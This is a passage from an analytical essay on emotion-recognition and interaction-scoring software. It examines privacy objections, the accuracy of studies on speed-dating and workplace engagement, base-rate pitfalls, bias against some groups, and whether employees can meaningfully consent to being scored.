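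Emotion scoring could do more than embarrass people, because they use emotional expressions to do things, such as apologise or reassure, as well as to report what they feel. *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) gives the example of someone who apologises while still irritated. The apology can be sincere, since it acknowledges a wrong and commits the person to putting it right, but it may fail if the other person's screen shows "irritation". A doctor who hides her worry to calm a patient faces the same risk. Prégent also worries that institutions will judge teachers by whether they felt irritated instead of by how well they contained their irritation.

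The worry about teachers also applies to call centres. An agent who stays courteous for ten minutes while a customer shouts has done the job well. Software that detected the agent's anger would report it as a problem, and the employer would be penalising the self-control it pays for. On a first date, people often act warmer than they feel, sometimes because they hope the feeling will follow and sometimes out of kindness, as when someone who has already decided against a second date still wants the other person to enjoy the evening.

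Earlier philosophers made related claims about privacy in general. Charles Fried argued in 1968 that love, friendship and trust depend on people being able to choose what they reveal and to whom. James Rachels added in 1975 that different relationships require different disclosures, so we tell a doctor things we would not tell an employer. Thomas Nagel thought "civilization would be impossible if we could all read each other's minds".

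Other recent writers mostly want the law to treat information about emotions as sensitive data. Prégent considers this useful but incomplete. Encryption would not have helped Alfred at dinner, although rules about data can limit who stores a score and for how long.

### What better accuracy changes

More accurate scoring weakens the argument that the software is unreliable but strengthens the argument that it is intrusive. Suppose software sorts 100 call-centre agents into "bored" and "interested". If it is right about 70 of them, any agent it labels bored can plausibly say that it made a mistake. If it is right about 95, the agents it judges correctly can no longer use that excuse, and the five it misjudges may be worse off than before because people are less likely to believe them.

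The choice of labels also affects how intrusive a score could be, and the best label for attraction, the person's own report, could make it most intrusive. A model trained on outside observers' ratings learns to reproduce an attentive listener's judgment, while one trained on people's own reports might learn to detect what listeners miss. The speed daters were poor judges of each other's flirting, so software that predicted their partners' reports well would give them information they could not pick up themselves.

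Attempts to reduce the software's errors can also make it more intrusive. Katirai describes a warning from other researchers that giving the software more context to reduce errors means collecting more data about people. A company that adds heart rate and video to its voice analysis may address complaints about accuracy but prompt more complaints about privacy.

Katirai argues that the technology can reveal things people don't want known if it works, and lead to false conclusions about them if it fails. This is a good reply to anyone who expects better engineering to settle the matter, but it doesn't prove that every use is wrong. If an employer saw only the average of moderately accurate scores for 50 people, that average wouldn't reveal any individual's feelings or lead to false conclusions about any one of them. The argument is strongest when someone attaches a score to a particular person.

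A system can also be intrusive without being perfectly accurate. Prégent imagines a surgeon, Marie, who is going through a bitter custody dispute and wants to keep it out of the hospital. As she arrives for work, a screen displays the message "Not emotionally ready to proceed", and her colleagues look up in surprise. The imagined system is flawless, but her colleagues would have reacted the same way to a mistaken one that they trusted. A wrong score that is widely believed can both misrepresent Marie and stop her from deciding how she appears at work.

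Anyone who wants a permanent ban also needs the intrusion argument. AI Now's researchers based their recommendation on the technology's "contested scientific foundations", so a company with good evidence of accuracy could reasonably ask for the ban to end. EPIC's lawyers avoid this problem by adding that the technology harms privacy and autonomy however well it works. Lena Podoletz, one of the writers Katirai reviewed, would likewise resist police use of even accurate systems in public spaces.

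### People already read each other

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has asked critics of surveillance why a security camera violates the privacy of passers-by if someone watching the street from a window does not. He later asked the same about machines that read minds, since people also work out what others are thinking. The question applies to emotion recognition too, because a supervisor who listens to a call can hear that the agent is bored, and nobody calls that a violation of privacy.

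Two of Ryberg's critics argued that the watcher's power matters. Annabelle Lever stressed that a state can coerce the people it watches, and Benjamin Goold that institutions can monitor people systematically and keep the records. Ryberg replied that this did not show any wrong to privacy in particular. He may be right, but a supporter of a ban can accept his point, because a law can forbid an abuse of power without calling it a privacy violation.

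Prégent tries to meet the challenge more directly. A person who reads a friend's feelings is guessing. The observer may think the friend is angry, ask, and learn that she is only tired, and she can read the observer too. Fully functional software would instead produce a constant, one-way diagnosis that she could not influence. Prégent compares the move from human guesses to such software with the change from mobile phones to smartphones, in which many small improvements eventually produced a different kind of device.

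This reply is weak because she assumes the threshold has been crossed. Fully functional systems have passed it by definition, but she concedes that it is almost impossible to say when a real technology passes it. Her comparison therefore can't show that a chatbot's guess about a transcript differs in kind from a friend's guess.

Prégent also quotes a more modest point from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum: one party recording the contents of your shopping cart every time affects your privacy differently from ten people who each glance into it on different days. Similarly, a colleague who overhears one tense call will probably forget it, but an employer with a score for every call over five years can look for a pattern that no colleague would have noticed. This difference already exists and doesn't depend on perfect software.

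Manners might also adapt, as they have to other technologies. People could learn that an apology is worth having from someone who is still annoyed, and pay less attention to the screen. Prégent answers that if people judged apologies by detected feelings, they would lose something valuable, the chance to commit themselves before their feelings catch up. But by her own account, a sincere apology never required the matching feeling, so people who understood this would have no reason to reject one because of a readout. Her fear is well founded only if most people keep judging an apology's sincerity by the readout, which is plausible but not inevitable.

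### Some people want to be scored

A complete ban would also stop people from using the software on themselves, and perhaps stop carers from using it for people who can't speak. EPIC's lawyers accept this consequence because they think other methods work as well. For example, governments can keep tired drivers off the road by limiting driving hours, and existing sensors can detect swerving. They are probably right about lorry drivers, but it is harder to find another method for someone who cannot report pain. Prégent would allow a system that alerted staff to distress in residents with dementia who can no longer put pain or fear into words.

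She would also let Alfred keep his watch if it showed him the results only when he chose to look. For Marie, she would replace the public alert with a confidential check, unless the hospital could prove that only visible alerts kept patients safe. These changes preserve much of the benefit, but an outright ban on the technology would rule them out. AI Now's narrower proposal leaves more room for private use.

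Prégent accepts that individual consent can justify monitoring for limited purposes in settings where emotional expression matters little, and suggests airport screening as a possible case. She gives consent much less weight at work. Marie may agree to be monitored as a surgeon, but the system cannot separate her emotions about work from those about her custody dispute, so it reports both. Prégent adds that emotional privacy supports practices that everyone shares, and one person cannot give them up on everyone else's behalf.

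The last step of the argument is less convincing when only the person who asked for the score sees it. A shy man who privately checks whether his own voice sounds bored doesn't make it harder for anyone else to be tactful. Scoring puts the shared practice of tact at risk when other people can see the results or start to expect them.

### From faces to transcripts

If a ban covers only one kind of input, companies can avoid it by switching to another. In 2019, AI Now's researchers described affect recognition as a branch of facial recognition. Taken literally, their proposed ban would not cover using a chatbot to score a transcript, which is now the easiest way to score a conversation. Katirai's review has the same gap, because it left out studies of emotion recognition from text.

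EPIC wants the law to cover any system that has the effect of inferring emotions or intentions, whether it uses text, audio, video or bodily measurements. Its example is Retorio, which sells coaching software for customer-service staff. Retorio said that the AI Act did not apply to its product because the software was only "checking facial expressions", but the product also tells employees what emotion other people might see in those expressions. Prégent likewise applies her conclusions to any technology that makes feelings comparably easy to read, whatever signals it uses.

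A definition this broad closes the loophole but also covers many other programs. A program that moves angry complaints to the front of the queue infers an emotion, and few customers would want it banned. A narrower law could follow EPIC in covering every type of input and AI Now in focusing on important decisions. An employer could then sort complaints by urgency but could not use a mood inferred from a face, a voice or a transcript to decide whom to promote. The law would still let someone ask a chatbot what their date felt, even though, under the intrusion argument, the date has as strong a claim to emotional privacy as an employee has.

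## Do the scores measure what they claim?

Critics call interaction scores unreliable, while supporters consider them a useful check on human judgement. Researchers have tested such scores since at least 2004, but a high accuracy figure can be misleading. In the 2025 study of ten Japanese daters, 97% of utterances left the dater's feelings unchanged, so software that always predicted "no change" would be right 97% of the time without analysing the conversation. A fair test therefore compares the software with a *baseline*, the result of guessing or following a simple rule.

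What a score measures also depends on whose rating the software had to match. A model that predicts very well how engaged a candidate looks to strangers may still be very bad at predicting how engaged the candidate felt.

### Attraction on speed dates

Speed dates suit this research because both people say afterwards whether they liked each other. In "Voices of Attraction", Madan, Caneel and Pentland (2004) tried to predict those answers from tone of voice. Veenstra and Hung (2011) call this the first attempt to interpret speed dates automatically. *Thin Slices of Interest* (Madan, 2005) gives a fuller account. The team recorded 60 five-minute dates between singles aged 21 to 45 from the MIT and Harvard community. After each date, both people answered yes or no to whether they were attracted to the other person, whether they wanted to stay in touch as friends, and whether they wanted to stay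 in touch for business. The software measured how much each person spoke, how much their pitch and loudness varied, how strongly each influenced the turn-taking, and how often the two went back and forth, but not what they said.

The models predicted women's answers about attraction with 71% accuracy and men's with 62 to 64%. The thesis's summary reports 75 to 80%, but only the models for friendship reached that range. How good 71% is depends on how many women said no. If 70% of them did, always guessing "no" would be almost as accurate. Madan also chose which voice measures to use after seeing how they related to the daters' answers, which tends to inflate accuracy. When Madan trained a model on one woman's dates alone, accuracy rose to 87.5%, but that was seven correct predictions out of only eight dates.

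The 2009 flirting detector had far more data, from 946 dates. Ranganath and colleagues tested whether the software could identify who said they had been flirting. It was correct for 71.5% of the women and 69.0% of the men, where guessing would get 50%. The daters themselves did worse, although they could see each other and the software had no visual information. Men judged women's flirting correctly 56.2% of the time, and women judged men's correctly 62.2% of the time.

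This is the best evidence that software can beat people at reading a date, but the test was easier than real use would be. The team trained and tested the software only on the top and bottom tenths of the ratings, leaving out the 80% from people who had flirted a little or about half the time. A dating service would have to score those dates too, and would probably do worse on them. The figures also come from about 200 examples for each sex, so each is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way. The software's lead over the women could be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain its 15-point lead over the men.

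The comparison with the daters also has a problem. A dater counted as right about a flirt if they had rated the flirting above 5 out of 10. Ranganath and colleagues think this favours the daters, since even a lukewarm 6 was enough. But a dater who rated everyone 5 or below would miss every flirt, even if they ranked their dates perfectly. Only the software had learned from labelled examples where to draw the line.

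For men's flirting, the choice of label made a large difference. The software was 79.5% accurate at predicting whether a woman thought her date had flirted, ten points better than at predicting whether he said he had. For women's flirting, it was 68.0% accurate at predicting the man's opinion, slightly worse than at predicting the woman's own report.

Two analyses of another set of dates gave very different results. Both used MatchNMingle, which contains data from speed-dating events in a bar, where 92 single people aged 18 to 30 wore movement sensors around their necks. After each three-minute date, they rated the other person from 1 to 7 as someone to see again, a friend, a short-term sexual partner and a long-term romantic partner. Because some sensors broke and some answers were unreadable, only about 400 dates among 72 people were usable. Kapcak, Vargas-Quiros and Hung (2019), in *Estimating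 Romantic, Social, and Sexual Attraction by Quantifying Bodily Coordination*, tried to predict the ratings from how the two people moved, for example whether one copied the other. Vargas Quiros, Kapcak and colleagues (2023), in *Individual and joint body movement assessed by wearable sensing*, tried again with the same dates and similar measures.

Both teams report the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen date on which a person was interested than to a randomly chosen one on which they were not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

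| Rated as | One person's interest, Kapcak and colleagues | Men's interest, Vargas Quiros and colleagues | Women's interest, Vargas Quiros and colleagues | Mutual interest, Kapcak and colleagues | Mutual interest, Vargas Quiros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to see again | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Friend | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Long-term romantic partner | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
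| Short-term sexual partner | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Mutual romantic interest looked quite predictable in a 2019 study, but a 2023 study predicted it about as well as chance. The 2023 team tested its models of one person's interest only on people whose dates had played no part in training. A dating app faces the same task whenever someone new signs up. This stricter test may be one reason those models scored lower, but it can't explain the fall in the scores for mutual interest, because there the team did not keep the people used for training and testing separate.

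The teams also differed in where they drew the line between interested and uninterested dates and in how they chose their measures. The 2019 team started with 3,808 measures of movement and kept those with a statistically significant relation to the ratings. If all 3,808 had been meaningless, about 190 would still have passed by chance. If the team used every date for this selection, including those it later used for testing, the test ratings had already influenced the model. The cause of the fall remains uncertain, but the 2023 figures for one person's interest are the better guide to how such a model would do with a new customer. Neither analysis rules out better results from speech or video, since a sensor on the chest misses most of what happens on a date.

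A model can also predict attraction without detecting anything special about a pair, because some people like nearly everyone they meet and some are liked by nearly everyone. *Is romantic desire predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) separated these general tendencies from the extra desire a person feels for someone in particular. The paper used questionnaires, not recordings. In two studies, single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences before going on four-minute speed dates. The models predicted 4 to 18% of the variation in how much people desired others in general and 7 to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them, but failed to predict the desire specific to a pair.

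According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, Joel thinks that something happens when two people meet that nobody can predict beforehand. A recording captures the meeting itself, so it might succeed where the questionnaires failed. But anyone testing a recording-based score should make the same separation between a person's general popularity and how well a particular pair got on. A score that picked out popular people would look accurate across a whole evening, but it would not show whether two daters had got on unusually well.

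### What a positive score means on one date

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags as interested. Suppose a service scores 100 dates, and the partner is interested on 20 of them. Suppose its detector is right about 70% of interested partners and 70% of uninterested ones, which is roughly what the older voice studies achieved. It correctly flags 14 of the 20 interested partners and wrongly flags 24 of the 80 uninterested ones. Only 14 of the 38 partners it flags, or 37%, are interested.

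The general rule is

share of positive scores that are true = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate (here 0.2), *s* is the share of interested partners whom the detector flags (0.7), and *f* is the share of uninterested partners whom it flags by mistake (0.3). This gives 0.14 / 0.38.

A positive score is still some evidence, since it raises the chance of interest from 20% to 37%. A negative score lowers it to about 10%, because six of the 62 partners without a flag are interested. But a dater who has heard that the detector is "70% accurate" will probably think a positive score means the other person is more likely than not to be interested, when the chance is only 37%. Someone who assumed that no partner was interested would be right on 80 of the 100 dates, ten more than the detector.

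A more accurate detector helps, but less than people might expect. If 20 of 100 partners were interested, a detector that is right 90% of the time would flag 18 of them and eight uninterested partners, so almost a third of its positive scores would be wrong. That share rises when the state being detected is rarer. In the 2019 analysis of MatchNMingle, only 13% of dates counted as mutual romantic matches. At that rate, only about 26% of the positive scores from a detector that is right 70% of the time would be correct.

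An employer looking for disengaged staff has the same problem if most staff are engaged. If ten of 100 agents are disengaged, the 70% detector would flag seven of them and 27 of the 90 engaged agents. Unlike daters, employers can score the same person many times. If the detector's mistakes on different calls were independent, a majority verdict over 25 calls would be right about 98% of the time. But some mistakes repeat. An agent with a naturally flat voice may sound bored on every call, and scoring more calls would then make the employer more confident in a wrong result.

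### Engagement, as people feel it and as others see it

Madan also tested whether interest in a conversation can be detected from people's voices, again using their own reports. Twenty people each had ten three-minute conversations with a partner of the same sex, on randomly chosen topics, and rated their interest in each from 1 to 10. The voice measures accounted for about 45% of the variation in the ratings. A simple model separated the men's high ratings (8 or more) from the rest with 74% accuracy.

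Madan dropped 38 sessions, mainly because the participants took turns speaking too rarely for the software to calculate one of its measures. Conversations in which people barely respond to each other may well be the dull ones, so the test probably left out some of the cases where an engagement detector's accuracy matters most.

The voice measures were also nearly as good at predicting a person's *average* rating over all ten conversations, accounting for about 40% of the variation. Among the women, the measures had little relation to whether a conversation was more or less interesting than usual. The software may have been detecting cheerful people or generous raters more than interesting conversations. A supervisor who compared two agents by such a score could end up rewarding the livelier personality.

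The higher figures for engagement come from studies that used observers' ratings. The correlations of 0.75 or more that Naim and colleagues reported for practice interviews measure how well their models matched the ratings of nine online workers. Madan, Gahalawat and colleagues (2023) reused those interviews in *Explainable Human-centered Traits from Head Motion and Facial Expression Dynamics* and found that clips as short as two seconds were enough to predict the observers' ratings reasonably well. This result calls for caution, because a two-second clip can hardly show how a candidate's interest in the questions changes. The models were probably responding to how the person generally looks and sounds.

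The same team warns that "accuracy" can be misleading. They also tested their models on 10,000 short clips of people talking to a camera, which observers had rated for personality. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, a common definition in this field, and it was high even when the predictions barely correlated with the ratings. This can happen because most of the ratings lay near the middle of the scale. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A program that gave everybody 0.5 would have an average error of about 0.12, so its seller could advertise it as 88% accurate.

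The strongest engagement results of 2026 also depend on observers. People watching the recordings supplied the labels for the competition-winning system of Yu and colleagues, and three viewers supplied the rapport ratings in the drugstore study by Sakuramoto and colleagues. The general-purpose models' success in that study is good evidence that a chatbot can stand in for a few attentive viewers, but much weaker evidence about what the shoppers felt. In *First Impressions*, a survey of software that judges personality from images and video, Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018) write that developers expect such software to predict only the state that observers attribute to a person, not the person's actual state.

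Of these studies, the tests on group discussions come closest to workplace meetings, and the most recent of them used a third kind of label. For a November 2026 conference paper, Ding and colleagues tested their PRIMA system on 22 recorded discussions in German, each about 20 minutes long. *Detecting Low Rapport During Natural Interactions in Small Groups from Non-Verbal Behaviour* (2018), which introduced the recordings, describes a quiet office with eight cameras and four microphones. Those conditions are easier for software than those in most meeting rooms. Balazia, Müller and colleagues report in *Bodily Behaviors in Social Interaction* (2022) that the 78 participants rated one another after the discussions on qualities such as leadership, liking and rapport.

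PRIMA detects 14 behaviours from video, such as crossing the legs, gesturing or touching the face. Ding and colleagues used the frequency of each behaviour to predict 204 ratings that participants gave one another. They always tested the predictions on a discussion that had not been used to fit the prediction model. The predicted and actual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.27 for rapport and 0.30 for dominance. Without PRIMA's extra training, the general-purpose model it builds on reached 0.18 and 0.21. For liking, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.05, which is small enough to be due to chance.

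A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation, which is far too little to judge an individual by. Better detection of the same behaviours would not help much, because the correlation for rapport rose only to about 0.36 when the researchers used human annotators' records instead of the software's. A system that also used words and voices might do better. But even a perfect result would describe how *other* participants felt about the person on camera, so a manager could not use it to find out who was bored.

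Some of the behaviours are hard even for people to see. Balazia and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the recordings. The annotators agreed fairly well on most behaviours but hardly agreed on when someone was leaning towards another person (0.13, where 1 is full agreement), a behaviour psychologists have linked to rapport. PRIMA's list includes all of the original 15 behaviours except this one.

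### Satisfaction, where companies can ask

Satisfaction should be the easiest of the three to check, because companies routinely ask customers to rate it. Hong and Potteiger compared GPT-4.1's estimates with customers' own ratings and found that the model was off by at least two points out of five in about 15% of the rated chats. An error that large can make a satisfied customer appear dissatisfied. A company could accept this when looking for trends across thousands of chats, but an agent could reasonably object to a warning based on only a few.

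The comparison also covers only the customers who left a rating, about 6% of the total. People who answer surveys may be unusually pleased or annoyed, which may make their chats easier to judge. The model's scores could be more accurate or less accurate for the other 94%. A company could find out by choosing chats at random and following up with those customers until most had answered.

Studies of spoken calls can use a weaker test. In the travel-agency study by Feng and Devillers, two students rated how satisfied the clients sounded, so even a model that matched their ratings perfectly might not measure how satisfied the clients were.

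Even when the software scores a customer's satisfaction correctly, a supervisor can also be wrong to treat that score as a measure of the agent's work. A customer who wanted a refund that company policy forbids may be dissatisfied however well the agent handled the call. To justify judging agents by these scores, a company would need to show that the scores still distinguished good agents from bad ones when the agents had dealt with similar problems and similar customers.

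### Faces as evidence of feelings

Many systems that use video rely on the idea that facial movements reveal feelings. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined that idea in the 2019 review that EPIC's lawyers cite. They asked how *reliable* the link is, meaning how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how *specific* it is, meaning whether people make that face only when they feel that emotion. These questions match the two error rates in the dating example. Software that detects anger by looking for scowls will miss angry people who do not scowl, and will mislabel people who scowl because they are concentrating or have a headache.

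Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face alone. Expressions varied substantially between cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation. A facial movement therefore carries some information about emotion, but it is weak evidence without knowledge of the person and the setting.

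The review dealt with emotions such as anger and fear. Engagement and attraction could in principle be easier to see, but the evidence on attraction is not encouraging. Vargas Quiros and colleagues describe a study of four-minute dates that found no sign that copying a partner's smiles, laughter or gestures predicted attraction. Whether the partners' heart rates and skin conductance rose and fell together did predict it, but an ordinary recording doesn't measure either. PRIMA's results for bodies are similar to the review's for faces. Body movements are only loosely related to how much rapport others feel, even when human annotators identify the movements.

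Context can help, and general-purpose models can use far more of it than older software could. A model with the transcript can tell that a customer laughed because the agent made a joke. But context can also mislead. Jacques Junior and colleagues describe the Kuleshov effect, in which viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the scenes around it. Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results, though they conclude that some version of the effect is real. Similarly, a model that processes an angry complaint may be too likely to label the agent's reply as angry.

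### Whose scores are most likely to be wrong

The speed-dating researchers reported results separately for men and women, and neither sex was consistently easier to score. Madan's models predicted women's attraction better than men's. In the 2023 analysis of MatchNMingle, the models detected friendly interest better in women (0.61 against 0.51 for men) but romantic interest better in men (0.60 against 0.52 for women). A service that used these models and published only an overall average would hide that its scores for women's romantic interest were close to worthless.

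These researchers did not break down their errors by race, accent or disability, and their samples would have made it difficult. The participants came mostly from universities, and those in MatchNMingle were all heterosexual and no older than 30. The evidence of racial bias that EPIC's lawyers cite comes from software that infers emotions from faces. Engagement scores from video may be biased too, but the size of any error will differ between systems, so each one needs its own test.

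Bias can enter through observers' labels. If the people who label the training videos see one group as colder or less interested, comparing the model's scores with more of their ratings won't reveal the problem, because the scores and the ratings will agree. In an example given by Jacques Junior and colleagues, researchers averaged faces from a large set of videos that observers had rated for personality. The average face of the people rated most open and most extraverted looked female, while that of the people rated lowest looked male.

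Culture affects the observers as well as the people they rate. The same survey describes an experiment in which researchers altered faces to look more aggressive, extraverted or trustworthy. Western participants identified these changes better than Asian participants. Developers usually average all the ratings of a person, which conceals such differences. If nine in ten raters come from one country, the average will mostly reflect how people there judge faces.

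The studies described here contain no measured error rates for people with different accents or disabilities, but the way some models work suggests who is at risk. The interview models of Naim and colleagues gave higher scores to fluent speech, so a candidate who stammers would probably lose marks, and someone speaking a second language might too. In PRIMA's test, touching the face and crossing the legs both lowered a person's predicted rapport. An autistic person who touches their face to stay calm, or someone with itchy skin, could get a low score while enjoying the discussion.

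A modest bias can have a large effect when an employer acts only on the lowest scores. Suppose an accent lowers agents' engagement scores by half a standard deviation, although these agents are just as engaged as their colleagues. The employer reviews anyone who scores below the cutoff for the bottom 10% of agents without the accent. About 22% of agents with the accent would be reviewed, more than twice the rate for the others. Scoring more calls would not correct this, because the accent is present on every call.

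Human judges make such mistakes too. Jacques Junior and colleagues cite research in which people judged strangers less accurately than they would have by ignoring appearance altogether. This finding is also a reason to doubt software that learns from such judgements.

### The study that would settle it

A score is fit for decisions about individuals only if it works on people its developers have never seen, in the setting where it will be used. Researchers should test it on new people at new workplaces or dating events, with the microphones and cameras that customers have. They should publish the pass mark before collecting any data, so nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards.

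The people being scored should report their own engagement, attraction or satisfaction straight after each conversation, before anyone sees a score. At work, the researchers must keep these answers from the employer, since employees who expect their boss to read them have good reason to claim enthusiasm. On dates, the researchers should ask each person in private whether they want to meet again, and then check whether they do. Long follow-ups are feasible. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2022), 208 single people reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months.

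The score then has to be more accurate than simpler methods, such as always giving the most common answer or relying on the judgment of the manager or dater who was there. It should also be more accurate than a prediction based on the person's own usual rating, because otherwise it may be measuring temperament. The researchers should report how many positive and negative scores were wrong at the real base rate, not in a sample with equal numbers of interested and uninterested people.

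Validation studies also need enough people from each group that might be scored unfairly. Estimating an error rate of about 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 people per group. A study covering several accents, several ethnic groups, autistic people and people who stammer would therefore need thousands of participants, while the MatchNMingle analyses had 72.

Passing this test would show that the score measures the state it is named after, but an employer also needs to know whether using it improves managers' decisions. Researchers could randomly assign some managers to see the scores and others to work without them. Reviewers who had seen neither the scores nor the managers' opinions would listen to complete calls and judge whether each warning or promotion was deserved. If the managers who saw the scores made no better decisions than the others, the employer would have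 no good reason to use the scores on individuals, however accurate they were.

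## Can employees refuse, and what does being scored do to them?

An employer can act on an interaction score whether or not it is accurate. An agent can lose a bonus over a mistaken engagement score, and sounding cheerful all day to score well is tiring even when the scores are accurate. Consent might make this acceptable, but only if employees are free to refuse.

### What employers use and what inventors propose

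There is little good information about use, because employers rarely announce that they score their staff's feelings and many of the published claims come from companies that sell the software. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, repeat an industry forecast that half of American employers would be monitoring their employees' mental wellbeing with "emotion AI" by 2024. The forecast doesn't show how many employers actually did so.

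The best-documented recent case is Burger King's. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the company was testing them in 500 American restaurants. A voice called Patty tells employees how to make menu items and warns managers when stock runs low. The system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. According to The Jerusalem Post, it listens from the time a car arrives until the car leaves, and the results can be used in a friendliness assessment for the whole restaurant. The company planned to expand the assistant to 7,000 North American locations by the end of 2026.

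Burger King denies that it is scoring individuals. In its statement in Inc.'s *Burger King's new AI assistant is designed to be helpful*, the company describes the keyword counts as aggregated and says it had "explored" them at some test sites. That may be true, but if one person works the drive-through on a quiet shift, the restaurant's figure for that shift is also that person's figure. Counting polite words is much cruder than inferring engagement, but employees can at least check whether they said a particular word.

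Evidence from call centres is harder to interpret. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023, 22 at BT or Teleperformance in Britain and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. The workers in Greece said the company monitored everything from toilet breaks to tone of voice. One of them, Eva, recalled being told she had not been "very empathic" and should lower her voice. But supervisors there also listened to calls, so her account doesn't show that software judged her tone.

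Interviews by Roemmich and colleagues provide clearer reports of automatic scoring. Of the 15 American workers interviewed in 2021, six said their employers used software to infer their feelings or other inner states. Three of the six were customer-service representatives, and the others included a teacher and a healthcare aide. One representative said that when the software flagged her as not perky enough on a call, she would get a whisper: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" The researchers identified these six from their answers to a screening survey and did not inspect the software, so some of the workers may have misunderstood what it did.

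Aware sells sentiment analysis for office messages, as described earlier. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, mentions that Zoom had announced plans to add emotion recognition to its existing sentiment analysis for meetings. The announcement shows what Zoom hoped to sell, but employers may never switch the feature on.

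Patent applications are weaker evidence of actual use, since an inventor can apply without having any customers, but they show what inventors think employers will want. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, searched US applications up to 2020 and found 86 that mentioned inferring the emotions of workers or job candidates. IBM had filed 16 of them. Nineteen of the 86 described employers using the results in performance evaluations, and some of these would have relied on a single source, such as recorded phone calls. One application suggested using the results for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting people with a positive attitude towards customers. Nearly half (41) did not describe their training data, so a reader could not tell whose ratings the software would learn to reproduce.

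The Institute for the Future of Work's *Data on our minds* (2024) uses the term *algorithmic affect management* for systems that feed inferences about workers' emotions and behaviour into software that manages them. It says these systems can make automated decisions about shifts, pay rates and performance ratings. When such decisions are automated, there is no supervisor to remember that an agent with a low score had a terrible morning. The institute accepts that the technology could improve safety and job design, but it links some uses to exploitation and stress. Its description of what these systems can do doesn't show how many employers use them this way.

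### What people expect from being scored

Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults. They first asked participants to rate how comfortable they would be with 28 imagined uses of emotion recognition by their employer, such as diagnosing mental illness early, and then asked what personal benefits and risks they saw.

| Point raised | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No benefit to me | 32% |
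| Employers could offer more support with health problems | 30.6% |
| Decisions could be less biased | 3% |
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Employers would believe incorrect results | 36% |
| Unfair decisions about dismissal, benefits or promotion | 33.4% |
| I would change my behaviour or feelings to suit the software | 7.6% |
| I would refuse, for example by quitting | 3.5% |

The imagined uses suggested benefits and never mentioned a risk, so if anything they should have made people more favourable. Yet a third still saw no benefit for themselves. The percentages count only people who thought to write about each point, so more than 3.5% might say they would refuse if asked directly.

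These figures are not national estimates, because the researchers added 106 people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness to a broadly representative sample of 289. More importantly, the survey measured what people expected of imagined systems, and people who have experienced real ones might be more or less worried.

### Why an employee's agreement counts for little

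Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a call-centre worker whose employer asked staff to sign a document allowing it to track their emotions by camera. He said that everyone felt obliged to sign because it was "all-in-or-nothing" and their jobs depended on it. By his account, a colleague who would not sign willingly had to leave. He was the only one of the six scored workers who mentioned an employer asking for consent.

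A signed consent form shows that an employee is willing only if they could have refused. When everyone must sign to keep their job, employees who hate the idea sign the same form as those who don't mind. Even without an explicit threat, refusing can be risky, because the employer decides who gets good shifts, promotions and references, and an employee who refuses may never find out whether the refusal counted against them. One respondent in the survey by Corvite and colleagues called employees' consent "largely illusory" for this reason.

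One reply is that all jobs involve accepting things people would rather avoid. People get up at five, wear uniforms and let supervisors listen to their calls because they want the wages. If they can validly agree to all that, it seems patronising to say they can't agree to being scored. Employers who score their staff might also have to pay more to attract them, which would compensate staff for being scored.

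This reply is somewhat convincing for people with other offers. A sought-after engineer who accepts scoring in return for a higher salary has probably made a real choice. But the reply assumes that applicants know about the scoring before they take the job and could work elsewhere. Most of the workers interviewed in Greece were migrants, and many jobs there were on short contracts. An employer can also introduce scoring years after hiring someone, when leaving would mean giving up seniority and friends. Consent is therefore weakest for the people with the fewest alternatives, who are probably also the easiest to monitor.

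Accepting a demand about work is also different from giving up information about oneself. An employer can reasonably require a receptionist to be polite, but it needs a further reason to find out whether she enjoys it. One worker told Roemmich and colleagues that if he was producing what the company needed, it shouldn't matter whether he felt "bad, sad, good or happy".

### Would opting in solve the problem?

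An employer could make scoring voluntary and promise not to punish anyone who declines. This is better than compulsory scoring, but it can fail even if the employer keeps its promise.

Suppose 100 agents know their own scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can choose whether to show them to their supervisor. A supervisor who has seen no scores will assume each agent is at the average of 50, so agents above 50 gain by sharing. The supervisor can then infer that the rest average about 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to share too. This continues until only the lowest scorers haven't shared, and the supervisor can tell that their scores are low. In practice, some agents will decline on principle, which makes a refusal harder to interpret. But agents are still under pressure to share, from their colleagues' choices as well as from the employer.

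The pressure disappears if only the agent sees the score and the employer can't tell who is using the software. Opting in can then be a free choice, much as it is for someone who practises with a virtual interview coach at home. But the employer must pay for information it will never receive. Suh, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that conflicts over incentives, data ownership and power make similar technology harder to deploy, even when it is meant to support people's wellbeing.

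### Would a union or works council solve it?

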